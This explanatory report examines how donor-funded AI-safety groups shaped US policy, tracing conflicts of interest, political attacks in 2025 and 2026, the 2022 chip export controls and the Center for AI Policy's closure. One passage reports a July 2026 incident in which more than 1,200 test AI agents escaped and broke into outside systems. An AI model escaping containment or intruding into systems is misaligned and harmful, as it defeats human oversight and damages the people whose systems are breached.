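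A shortage of people could have produced much the same table. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that very few people both worried about the long-term effects of AI and had the skills for policy work. Groups in a small field will keep hiring the same people. Anyone starting a fellowship in AI policy in 2021 would probably have looked to CSET, where Zwetsloot had learned how hard recruiting was.

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board raises a concern about conflicts of interest that is harder to dismiss, because he recommended money for research centres that were proposing rules for companies like Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, but directors have a duty to act in their company's interests whether or not they own shares in it.

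RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested". He nevertheless left the trust in December 2023. Nine months later, Cruz's letter still described him as a trustee.

### Whether the network serves AI companies

Politico found ties between Moskovitz, the main donor, and OpenAI beyond Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI had shared a board member. Critics concluded from these ties and the network's support for licensing that the network was protecting large AI companies from competition.

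The 2023 order gives some support to Levine's argument that rules for the most advanced systems mainly burden rich companies. Its reporting rules for general-purpose models began at 10²⁶ operations, which Alstott had told senators was several times more than any existing system had used. At first, the rules therefore affected only companies planning the very largest models. But reporting is a much lighter duty than getting a licence, and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, so the order cannot show who would have gained from licensing.

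Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was the most obvious financial conflict. In 2025 he transferred the stake, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Washington Examiner, 2026), but the charity still had an interest in Anthropic's success.

That interest could soon grow much larger and extend well beyond Moskovitz. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of safety funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion in total to all causes by late 2025. If funding comes close to the estimate, many groups that propose rules for AI companies will depend on money that shrinks when those companies' shares fall.

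Nobody has yet shown that such a group softened a proposal for this reason. Stan's own example counts against the idea, since Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a serious security failure at OpenAI.

Karnofsky dealt with his own conflict of interest by leaving Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, though he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He said that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that people were confused about this because he used to oversee it. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from clearing up the confusion, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to get away from the power funders have over people who need grants. In early 2025 he went to work at Anthropic.

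### Present-day harms and a shared culture

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from biased software, misinformation and threats to privacy and copyright. Venkatasubramanian said that Congress pays so little attention to technology that people felt they would get only "one shot". Hiday answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

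Later events give the critics limited support. Executive Order 14110, the document RAND influenced most, also had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing in the Capitol on harms to civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended. Congress later passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with a present-day harm. Critics of the catastrophic-risk groups also used the House letter to NIST. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter when urging the agency to develop safety methods that protect people's rights.

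Congress might have done more about these harms without the talk of extinction, or it might have given AI less attention altogether, and there is no way to observe which. The donors' narrow interests are easier to show. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes this kind of philanthropy as unusually focused on technical problems, such as understanding opaque models, and less on social ones. But donors who worry about extinction might not have funded research on biased software anyway, so their preferences don't prove that they took money from it.

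Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, suggest how people could act alike without making joint decisions. Their study, published in the journal First Monday, treats the field as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and common ways of deciding what is true. They examined four activities that hold it together:

- online forums and career advice
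- forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities
- research papers on AI safety
- competitions with cash prizes

Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence* (a book about the dangers of advanced AI) and follows online forums, and who takes a job at an AI company as a result. Students like this who go on to work in think tanks, companies and government offices may recommend similar policies without being told to, because they have been reading the same things for years. They share this information through public websites, so a reporter looking for secret emails would miss most of it.

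The four activities mostly take place outside Washington, however. The study also does not examine rival communities in depth, so it cannot show whether people in AI safety agree with each other more than, say, civil rights lawyers or economists do. Muehlhauser also believed that most of the people his governance grants supported did not share his longtermism.

The groups' insular culture may be a weakness for them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual world, existential risk researchers avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The House members' complaint about peer review was a small example. Doing without outside reviewers is harder for a centre that wants to advise Congress than for one that mainly wants to persuade people who already agree with it.

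### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The accusations became more frequent after Republicans took power, and their evidence varies a great deal.

Late in 2025 the Washington Examiner suggested that Horizon's fellows had helped advance the goals of effective altruists. One of its examples was Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the example is evidence only of a staffing link. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions.

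The newspaper's April 2026 article used government documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a former colleague from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, which weakens any suggestion that Open Philanthropy paid for a White House official.

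The more serious charge, that the arrangement helped Anthropic, depends on Moskovitz's investment in the company and its later support for export controls. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that links to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors were dictating anyone's opinions. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

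In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked the movement after several prominent people in AI had called for slower development. Scribner (2026) collected the statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of seeking regulation that would hold America back. The posts were part of an organised online campaign, which Gold (2026) describes in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

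These statements are about the movement's ideas and their effect on competition with China, and the ones reporters quoted included no evidence of how the groups made decisions. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If that was the aim, it had not obviously worked, since 63% of Americans in a poll they cite thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

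The administration's policy was also closer to its opponents' than the slogans suggested. Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but in 2026 he issued Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order includes some tasks similar to those in the old one and expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models without requiring licences.

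Two press investigations that autumn relied mainly on the groups' backers and associates. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused organisations that warn about AI of depending on Anthropic's allies. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student publication The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) went further and alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down.

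Wang's case begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside systems. Two members of Congress introduced bills two days later. In an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

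Wang links the letter to effective altruism by citing Encode's donors, which include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the careers of Guidelight's two leaders. Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview. Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic's donations also reached. Adler also worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, an unlikely background for someone campaigning to slow technological progress, since the institute promotes it.

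The shared funders and people do not show that anyone planned the campaign before the incident. The speed of the response is better evidence of preparation, because seven days is not long to write a letter and collect 1,300 signatures. But advocates often keep proposals ready until the news makes them popular, and AI company employees had their own reasons to be alarmed that week. Encode and Guidelight acted jointly on the letter and do not seem to have hidden it.

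## A case history of chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This rule is the strongest candidate for a national policy that grew out of donor-funded research, and enough of its history is public to trace it from the first paper to the final text.

Advanced chips are a good point of control because AI developers need thousands of them and very few companies can make them. In CSET's 2020 report *AI Chips*, Khan and Mann wrote that chips designed for AI are tens to thousands of times as efficient at AI work as ordinary processors. A thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of the usual improvement in processors. Chips are also easier to control than software because someone has to ship them, while anyone can copy software. An export control requires the seller to apply to the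 Commerce Department for a licence before sending a listed product to a listed country or buyer. Officials may judge each application on its merits or apply a "presumption of denial", which means they will nearly always refuse. The foreign direct product rule also lets Commerce control goods made abroad with American technology. Because every chip factory uses some American equipment, the rule can bring every advanced AI chip in the world under American control, as the legal publication Lawfare explained.

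### What CSET recommended

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called photolithography. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) reported that firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which cost over $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best kind.

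Khan estimated that without these machines, and some American and Japanese ones, China's factories would eventually make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of chips.) AI chips were then usually 16 nanometres or below. The best lithography machines were already on the allies' control lists, but officials often granted licences for them. Khan suggested refusing most or all of these licences.

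In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn, the CSET researcher who later ran for Congress in Oregon, warned against broad controls on chips. He argued that China would build its own chip industry if it could buy chipmaking machines but not chips. He gave the example of a Chinese supercomputer for which the United States had refused to let Intel supply processors. China used its own processors, and the supercomputer was the fastest in the world for two years.

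*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) recommended that the United States and its allies first slow China's construction of advanced chip factories by withholding machines, materials and some software. If that failed, they could restrict chip design tools. If China still depended on imported chips, they should withhold them from the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers but keep selling to ordinary businesses. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on foreign chips, far more than the $15 billion a year in subsidies China gave its own industry. Khan thought a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" American chip companies by cutting off sales to these buyers.

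He also compared several places to draw the line between permitted and forbidden technology:

| Cutoff | Cost of relying on older chips, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment purchases at stake (projection for 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None |

A cutoff at 45 nanometres would have held China back furthest, but it would have cost the toolmakers the most sales, and China already had many factories of that generation. Khan expected a cutoff at 28 or 16 nanometres to work for longer.

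CSET also condensed the argument into a brief that officials could read in minutes, *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*. It repeated the advice to bar exports of advanced machines jointly with the Netherlands and Japan, and to keep controls on chips targeted.

Most of this is conventional national security analysis. The 2021 paper comes closest to the donors' concerns in a short passage on AI governance, which proposes that sellers report who buys AI chips. Governments could then deny chips to buyers whose unsafe AI development might start a "race to the bottom" on safety. In a note to his July 2021 post *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser listed CSET's chip studies among the research he had found especially informative since 2015. But he also reported little agreement on whether slower AI progress would be safer, so he is unlikely to have regarded slowing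 China's AI as a settled goal.

### From CSET to the White House

Several people connected with CSET's chip research joined the White House soon after the 2021 paper:

- Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, served in senior posts from March 2021 to June 2022.
- Saif Khan, who had written the main studies, became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC) in April 2021.
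- Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, came on the IPA assignment that Matheny arranged and the government ultimately paid for.
- Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written a CSET report on working with allies on AI, coordinated technology policy at the NSC.

Jeff Alstott, later of RAND, had commented on Khan's 2019 paper. Flynn's acknowledgments include Matheny, Khan and Remco Zwetsloot, who later directed Horizon. These comments and acknowledgments show that the group shared information about chip controls before any of its members could act on it, as one would expect of colleagues.

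CSET also learned from people who had written export rules. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at Commerce until 2017, joined as a senior fellow in February 2022.

Reporters connect Buchanan with the chip controls more often than anyone else. In an April 2026 article on his assignment, the Washington Examiner noted that the news site Semafor had called him "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. The conflict of interest the Examiner alleged depends on Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls.

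Buchanan denied any breach of the ethics rules and said he had worked his whole career to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used IPA assignments to hire AI experts.

His reply does not prove that nobody influenced him, but the financial theory is weak. Anthropic had not released a product when the controls were issued. Controls that weaken Chinese AI companies help all of their American rivals, including OpenAI and Google, and Nvidia had the most to lose. Buchanan's academic work on AI and security explains his interest more simply.

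The same article misleadingly says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". The administration rescinded the AI diffusion rule, a separate measure that Biden's officials issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licenses for AI chip exports to every country except 18 of America's closest allies, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes the 2022 rule as the first round of controls, aimed at China. Trump did not cancel the 2022 rule along with the diffusion rule, so the rescission has little bearing on the policy that CSET's former staff worked on in 2022.

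### The October 2022 rule

The public first learned of the controls on 1 September 2022, when a partial disclosure revealed limits on what Nvidia and AMD could sell to China. The full rule explained them five weeks later, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October and those on chips two weeks later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

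The table compares the advice in Khan's 2021 paper with the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

| Subject | CSET's advice | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse licences for advanced machines, above all lithography | New licence requirement for certain advanced machines, with a presumption of denial for China's advanced factories |
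| Cutoff for logic chips, which do calculations | 28 or 16 nm | 16 or 14 nm |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt those of allied companies, on conditions | Judge their applications case by case |
| Supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing centres | New ban on unlicensed supplies for supercomputers; wider controls on 28 listed organisations |
| Foreign staff of American companies | Avoid strict limits | Main chip licence requirement does not apply to them |
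| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Two new versions of it, and a third expanded |
| Allies | Act with the other producing countries | Act alone |
| Ordinary commercial buyers in China | Allow sales | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips |
| Cloud computing | Check who is buying large amounts | No control |

The first five rows match fairly well. The cutoff is weaker evidence than it looks, because chipmakers had adopted a new transistor structure at about 16 nanometres that needed different tools. An engineer who had never heard of CSET could have chosen the same cutoff for that reason. The treatment of foreign-owned factories is a more specific match, but Samsung and other companies from allied countries had plants in China and strong reasons to ask for it themselves.

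The differences are few but important. CSET had wanted chip sales to Chinese businesses to continue, but the government stopped sales of the best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, some 1,600 of them from the controls on chips and computers, the part of the policy that CSET had advised against. Flynn had objected to controlling chips before controlling chipmaking machines. Controlling both at once partly addressed his objection, but nothing addressed Khan's warning about lost sales.

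The government also acted before its allies. It had reportedly pressed other countries to adopt similar controls, then went ahead without public commitments from them, according to AIP, a physics institute that reports on science policy. Officials said some allies wanted to act but feared retaliation from China, the NZ Herald reported. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) described the choice as one between acting alone at once and spending longer to bring allies along. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, which brought the policy closer to CSET's plan.

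Two of the gaps soon caused trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips through the cloud. Nvidia also sold China slightly slower chips that Commerce considered "nearly comparable" for training AI models, according to CSIS (2025). Commerce extended the controls to many more chips in October 2023 and tightened them again in December 2024 and January 2025.

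Some of Khan's fears about acting alone also seem to have come true. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls pushed Chinese factories to replace American machines with ones from China or third countries. In a September 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra answered that China had been determined to make its own chips since the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. He thought the controls should be judged against how far ahead China would be if it had been free to buy everything.

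### Testing the explanations

A paper can precede a rule without causing it. Political scientists handle such cases by process tracing, which means working out what each explanation predicts at each step and comparing the predictions with the record. CSET's research came before the rule, as it must have if it influenced the rule, but so did a great deal of other writing about China and chips, so the timing is weak evidence. An early draft containing Khan's wording, or an official's account of who proposed the ban on commercial sales, would be much stronger evidence, but neither is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security also issued the rule without first inviting public comments, citing urgency, so there is no file of submissions showing who had asked for what.

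**CSET's people and research.** If CSET shaped the rule, its people should have been in a position to do so, and the rule should resemble their advice. The evidence fits the first prediction well. Matheny left four months before the rule came out in October 2022, but it could easily still reflect his work, and reporters credit Buchanan with a leading part. The second prediction holds only in part, because the rule did not match CSET's papers on commercial chip sales. That mismatch counts more against the influence of the papers than against the influence of the people who wrote them, who may have changed their minds as AI improved. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that expected progress in language models was a big focus in 2022, though officials found it easier to explain that chips could help to design nuclear weapons. When he gave the interview, he was head of national security policy at Anthropic,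 which favours strong controls, so he had a reason to stress AI.

The rule's own explanation stresses weapons, military modernisation and surveillance. It mentions AI several times but does not discuss accidents or loss of control. This could mean that longtermist concerns played no part, or that officials who had them chose arguments that more people would accept.

Several of the legal methods in the 2022 controls were older than CSET's advice, as one would expect if the controls mainly extended what the government was already doing. In 2020 the first Trump administration required a licence for chips that any factory in the world made for Huawei with American equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC complied, which showed that the method worked. Khan described that rule in 2021 and listed the approach among his options, so in this case CSET took an idea from the government. The Dutch government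 had also decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to send its best machines to China. Khan's first paper came out in December of that year. But the Huawei rules covered only one company, and they do not explain why the 2022 controls applied to a whole country or singled out chips for AI.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to work with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Biden's new appointees may have given more weight to a report from an official body than to one from a university. But Matheny was one of the commissioners and had recommended joint controls on these machines to a House committee in September 2020. The commission was therefore partly another route by which CSET's advice could reach the government,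 so it is a poor rival explanation for the controls.

Officials' own views of China help explain why the rule was stricter than CSET's advice. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which went beyond the older idea of staying a couple of generations ahead. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the speech as stating the aim behind the controls. A month later Sullivan said that think tanks and universities had discussed protecting a few critical technologies very strictly for years and that "we are now implementing it" (quoted in Picarsic and de la Bruyere 2024, *The need to move beyond America's new containment*). He was crediting think tanks in general, and a senior official has good reason to present a drastic step as a familiar idea.

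**Pressure from industry.** Companies that sell to China would have wanted weaker controls, or none. Nvidia did not expect the 2022 rule, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and lost sales because of it. Industry's wishes do not explain why the government adopted the controls, though they may explain some of the softer provisions, such as a temporary licence that let companies keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test chips for customers elsewhere.

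The evidence fits the view that the controls had several sources. Worry about China was the motive, and the Huawei rules provided a legal method that worked. People from CSET brought detailed knowledge of the supply chain and of how much AI depends on computing. Without them, the government would probably still have tightened controls on Chinese chipmakers. The focus on AI chips is hardest to imagine without people who had studied the subject, but it is also where the rule departed furthest from what CSET had published.

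The records prove that Matheny recruited Buchanan and that the studies' main author served on the NSC staff while the administration prepared the rule, but they give only indirect evidence of how much any of these people contributed to the text. No published document shows a donor asking for chip controls or commenting on a draft.

The October 2022 controls also came too early to be a product of the full division of labour between research, advocacy and staff placement. Most of the advocacy groups did not yet exist, and the fellowship that became Horizon had only just placed its first class, with no AI fellow at the Commerce Department or the White House. Donors had paid for the research, but the researchers and their colleagues then went into government through ordinary appointments and an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

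### The GAIN AI Act and the retreat of 2025

By 2025 all three kinds of work were in place, and chip controls were weakening. This began with the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the existing limits. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, called on Commerce to stop the shipments. Caleb Watney had co-founded the think tank before he joined Coefficient Giving. Nvidia disclosed shortly after the paper came out that the government had stopped the shipments, but officials had almost certainly made that decision before the paper could have reached them. This is a reason not to rely on dates alone in the 2022 case.

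Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the new restriction. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the government had gone too far, because American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for research and China would speed up its own production. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case to Trump in person, and Trump dropped the ban. Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter to the commerce secretary, but it did not change the decision.

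Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act that summer. It would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It would also have let American companies that the government trusted build data centres in the Middle East without export licences, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). Microsoft publicly backed the bill, while Nvidia opposed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that a lack of chips was not holding American companies back, which weakened the argument for giving them priority.

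Banks's office did not say whether its Horizon fellow had worked on the bill. The Washington Examiner reported that during the fellowship, Banks's staff also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. The letters show that Banks was interested in the subject before the bill, but not whether the fellow contributed to that interest. Finding out would require knowing what Banks thought about chips before the fellow arrived, or who wrote the first draft.

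Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned for the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action named it in a lobbying report. People with no obvious ties to longtermism also supported tighter controls. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* made an "America First" case for banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. A senator who wanted to be tough on China could have reached the same position without the influence of an AI safety fellow or advocate.

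The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025. That month Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a share of the revenue.

Researchers, advocates and placed staff together were therefore not enough to pass the bill, while the 2022 rule had gone through without most of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because an administration can issue an export rule once its own officials agree, but a bill needs both chambers and usually the president. Advocates may also have got the bill further than it would have gone without them. Still, the case suggests that a few experts working for a president who shares their aims can achieve more than a much larger effort aimed at a president who does not.

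The administration had also lost many of its own experts. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that cuts had gutted the National Security Council's work on export controls and that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official said. Thousands of licence applications were waiting for a decision, which also delayed sales of permitted chips.

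CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that, as the year began, the administration was holding off on new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, to protect a fragile trade truce with China. Commerce still required licences for the most advanced chips, as it had since 2022, but it had started to allow sales that the Biden administration would have refused.

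## What the advocacy groups' own accounts show

Most lobbying happens in private meetings, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the lobbyists. The fullest account is of the Center for AI Policy, and it exists largely because the group failed. Green-Lowe wrote his posts while trying to save the group, and after it closed, one of his former staff published a frank explanation of what had gone wrong. Both wanted readers to fund advocacy, so their admissions are more credible than their praise.

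### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to work on legislation, became executive director and for most of 2024 also wrote the funding applications. The group averaged about six full-time staff and reached its full size of ten in January 2025, five months before it ran out of money.

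Its main product was a model bill, a complete draft law that a member of Congress could introduce. The first version, in April 2024, proposed a licensing system. A revision a year later relied more on private auditors, in the hope of attracting Republicans. A small government office could still block the release of an AI system if it thought the audit was inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 AI chips in a quarter would have had to report those sales. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could have sued the developer.

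Senators had produced much less. Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page outline of their licensing plan but no bill. Mitt Romney and three colleagues turned their two-page outline into a bill in December 2024, but it covered only the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The Center for AI Policy had the most complete text, but it never found a powerful sponsor.

The group counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, most of them in the second year. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At that rate, 400 meetings would cover only 100 of the 535 members' offices for one year. The meetings were a lot of work for two lobbyists, but most offices can have had little contact with them.

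It also held eight briefings, which reached more than 150 congressional staff. Many covered subjects that aides already cared about, such as AI in schools or the music business. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the risks of AI, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, spent half an hour at the exhibits.

Green-Lowe says congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would break Washington custom, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills became law, though that Congress passed very few laws.

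A smaller achievement is easier to verify and more informative about the state of the field. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have provided $5 million to work out how laboratories should check the identity of people who order synthetic DNA. The idea had support from a respected research centre, as RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate in 2023 that synthetic genes be screened, but the bill's only listed endorser was the Center for AI Policy.

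The former employee said "we don't really know" whether all this activity had made a difference.

Green-Lowe's account is some of the best evidence of how advocacy groups divided the work among themselves. His group spent less time on bills to fund NIST and provide computing power for academics because Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy already specialised in those subjects. It concentrated on mandatory safety rules, which few others were willing to demand. The groups seem to have arrived at this division by noticing what the others were doing.

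He also tried to get American advocates to coordinate. He found this "somewhat helpful", but the groups had different funders, principles and interests, and sharing their plans did not lead them to adopt a common one. At times they may not have known what the others had done. Green-Lowe wrote that the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI, but Alstott had sent his detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional aides that April.

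### Why its money ran out

In 2024 the group could raise money faster than it could hire. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise that person's salary for a year. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month.

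Green-Lowe asked individual readers for money, and at least one gave $10,000, but the appeal did not raise enough. The Center for AI Policy laid off most of its staff and stopped most of its work in June 2025. It kept a small reserve to review bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to start again.

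The table combines Green-Lowe's account of his fundraising with the former employee's search of published grants.

| Funder | Center for AI Policy | Other 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several grants | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and others |
| Open Philanthropy | Refused in 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Longview | Refused in 2025 | None listed |
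| Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants | Refused in 2025 | None found |
| Future of Life Institute | Decision due in June 2025 | Encode; also lobbies itself |
| Founders Pledge | Does not fund 501(c)(4)s | None |

Green-Lowe said that none of the funders who refused him offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that his group was a poor use of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the group's main known backer, had also announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s.

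The former employee offered three explanations for the closure: the group's own mistakes, the high standard that funders set for advocates, and a bias towards research throughout the field.

The worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some people ended up in jobs that did not suit them, the group lacked technical expertise, and a reorganisation only partly solved the problem. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One person who left had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, and was not excited about the team.

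The former employee started writing believing that funders opposed advocacy in general. Several people who knew the funders well read the draft and blamed problems specific to the group, and the former employee came to give those problems more weight. Their explanation is more plausible because other advocacy groups had started up in the same period without any public sign of financial trouble, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

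Bias towards research is the weakest explanation for the closure, though it may help explain why advocates had so little money overall. The former employee estimated that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy. The last two posts of Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* urged funders to hire people from politics and from mainstream philanthropy. But grantmakers' backgrounds can hardly have changed much between 2024, when funding came easily, and 2025, when it stopped. The former employee also thought that funders preferred projects with quick, concrete results. That preference should have helped a group that could report 406 meetings, 122 blog posts and 46 appearances in the press.

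A high standard is a more plausible explanation for the refusals. Funders reportedly wanted an outstanding leader and a staff with long experience of Congress or AI safety, and a group that began with four novices would have struggled to meet that standard. But a strict funder and a weak applicant both lead to a refusal, so we can't tell from the refusals alone which was the cause. A list of the other advocates the funders turned down would help, but they have not published one.

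Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal had the same difficulty. One warned that funders often know damaging things about a group that they won't say in public, so anyone who gives after every large donor has refused should wonder why they refused. Another had worked with Green-Lowe's group and called its staff highly competent.

Each refusal did more harm because funding was so concentrated. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* says Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. As a private foundation, Good Ventures could not have paid for the group's lobbying anyway, but smaller donors who look to Open Philanthropy's judgement may have taken its refusal as a sign that the group was not good enough.

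### Funders' reasons for caution

A common worry is that advocates compete for officials' time, so an aide who has already met a clumsy group may not agree to meet a better one. The former employee replied that a good event makes officials more interested, and pointed out that Foster had attended other AI safety events since the demonstrations in 2025.

Foster already had an unusual interest in technology, so he is a poor guide to the average office. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical aide with several subjects to cover could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. His former colleague used that figure to argue for more advocates, but it also supports the funders' position. A single half-hour meeting would use up all of that time, so it matters a great deal who gets the meeting. The argument for more advocates works only if meetings lead aides to set aside more time, and neither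 author had data on that.

Funders also fear that a bad rule would be hard to repeal. On average, Congress has fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year session, so a mistake could last for decades. Advocates can reduce this risk by writing an expiry date into a bill or by requiring Congress to renew the law. The former employee challenged critics to show which clause of the group's bill would do harm. That is a fair request, but a funder who is unsure whether regulation would help may not be able to point to a clause.

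Funders' most serious worry is that advocacy could make AI safety one party's cause, as happened with climate change. The Center for AI Policy tried to avoid this by working with both parties. Its former employee added that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so the choice was whether careful or careless people would do the advocacy.

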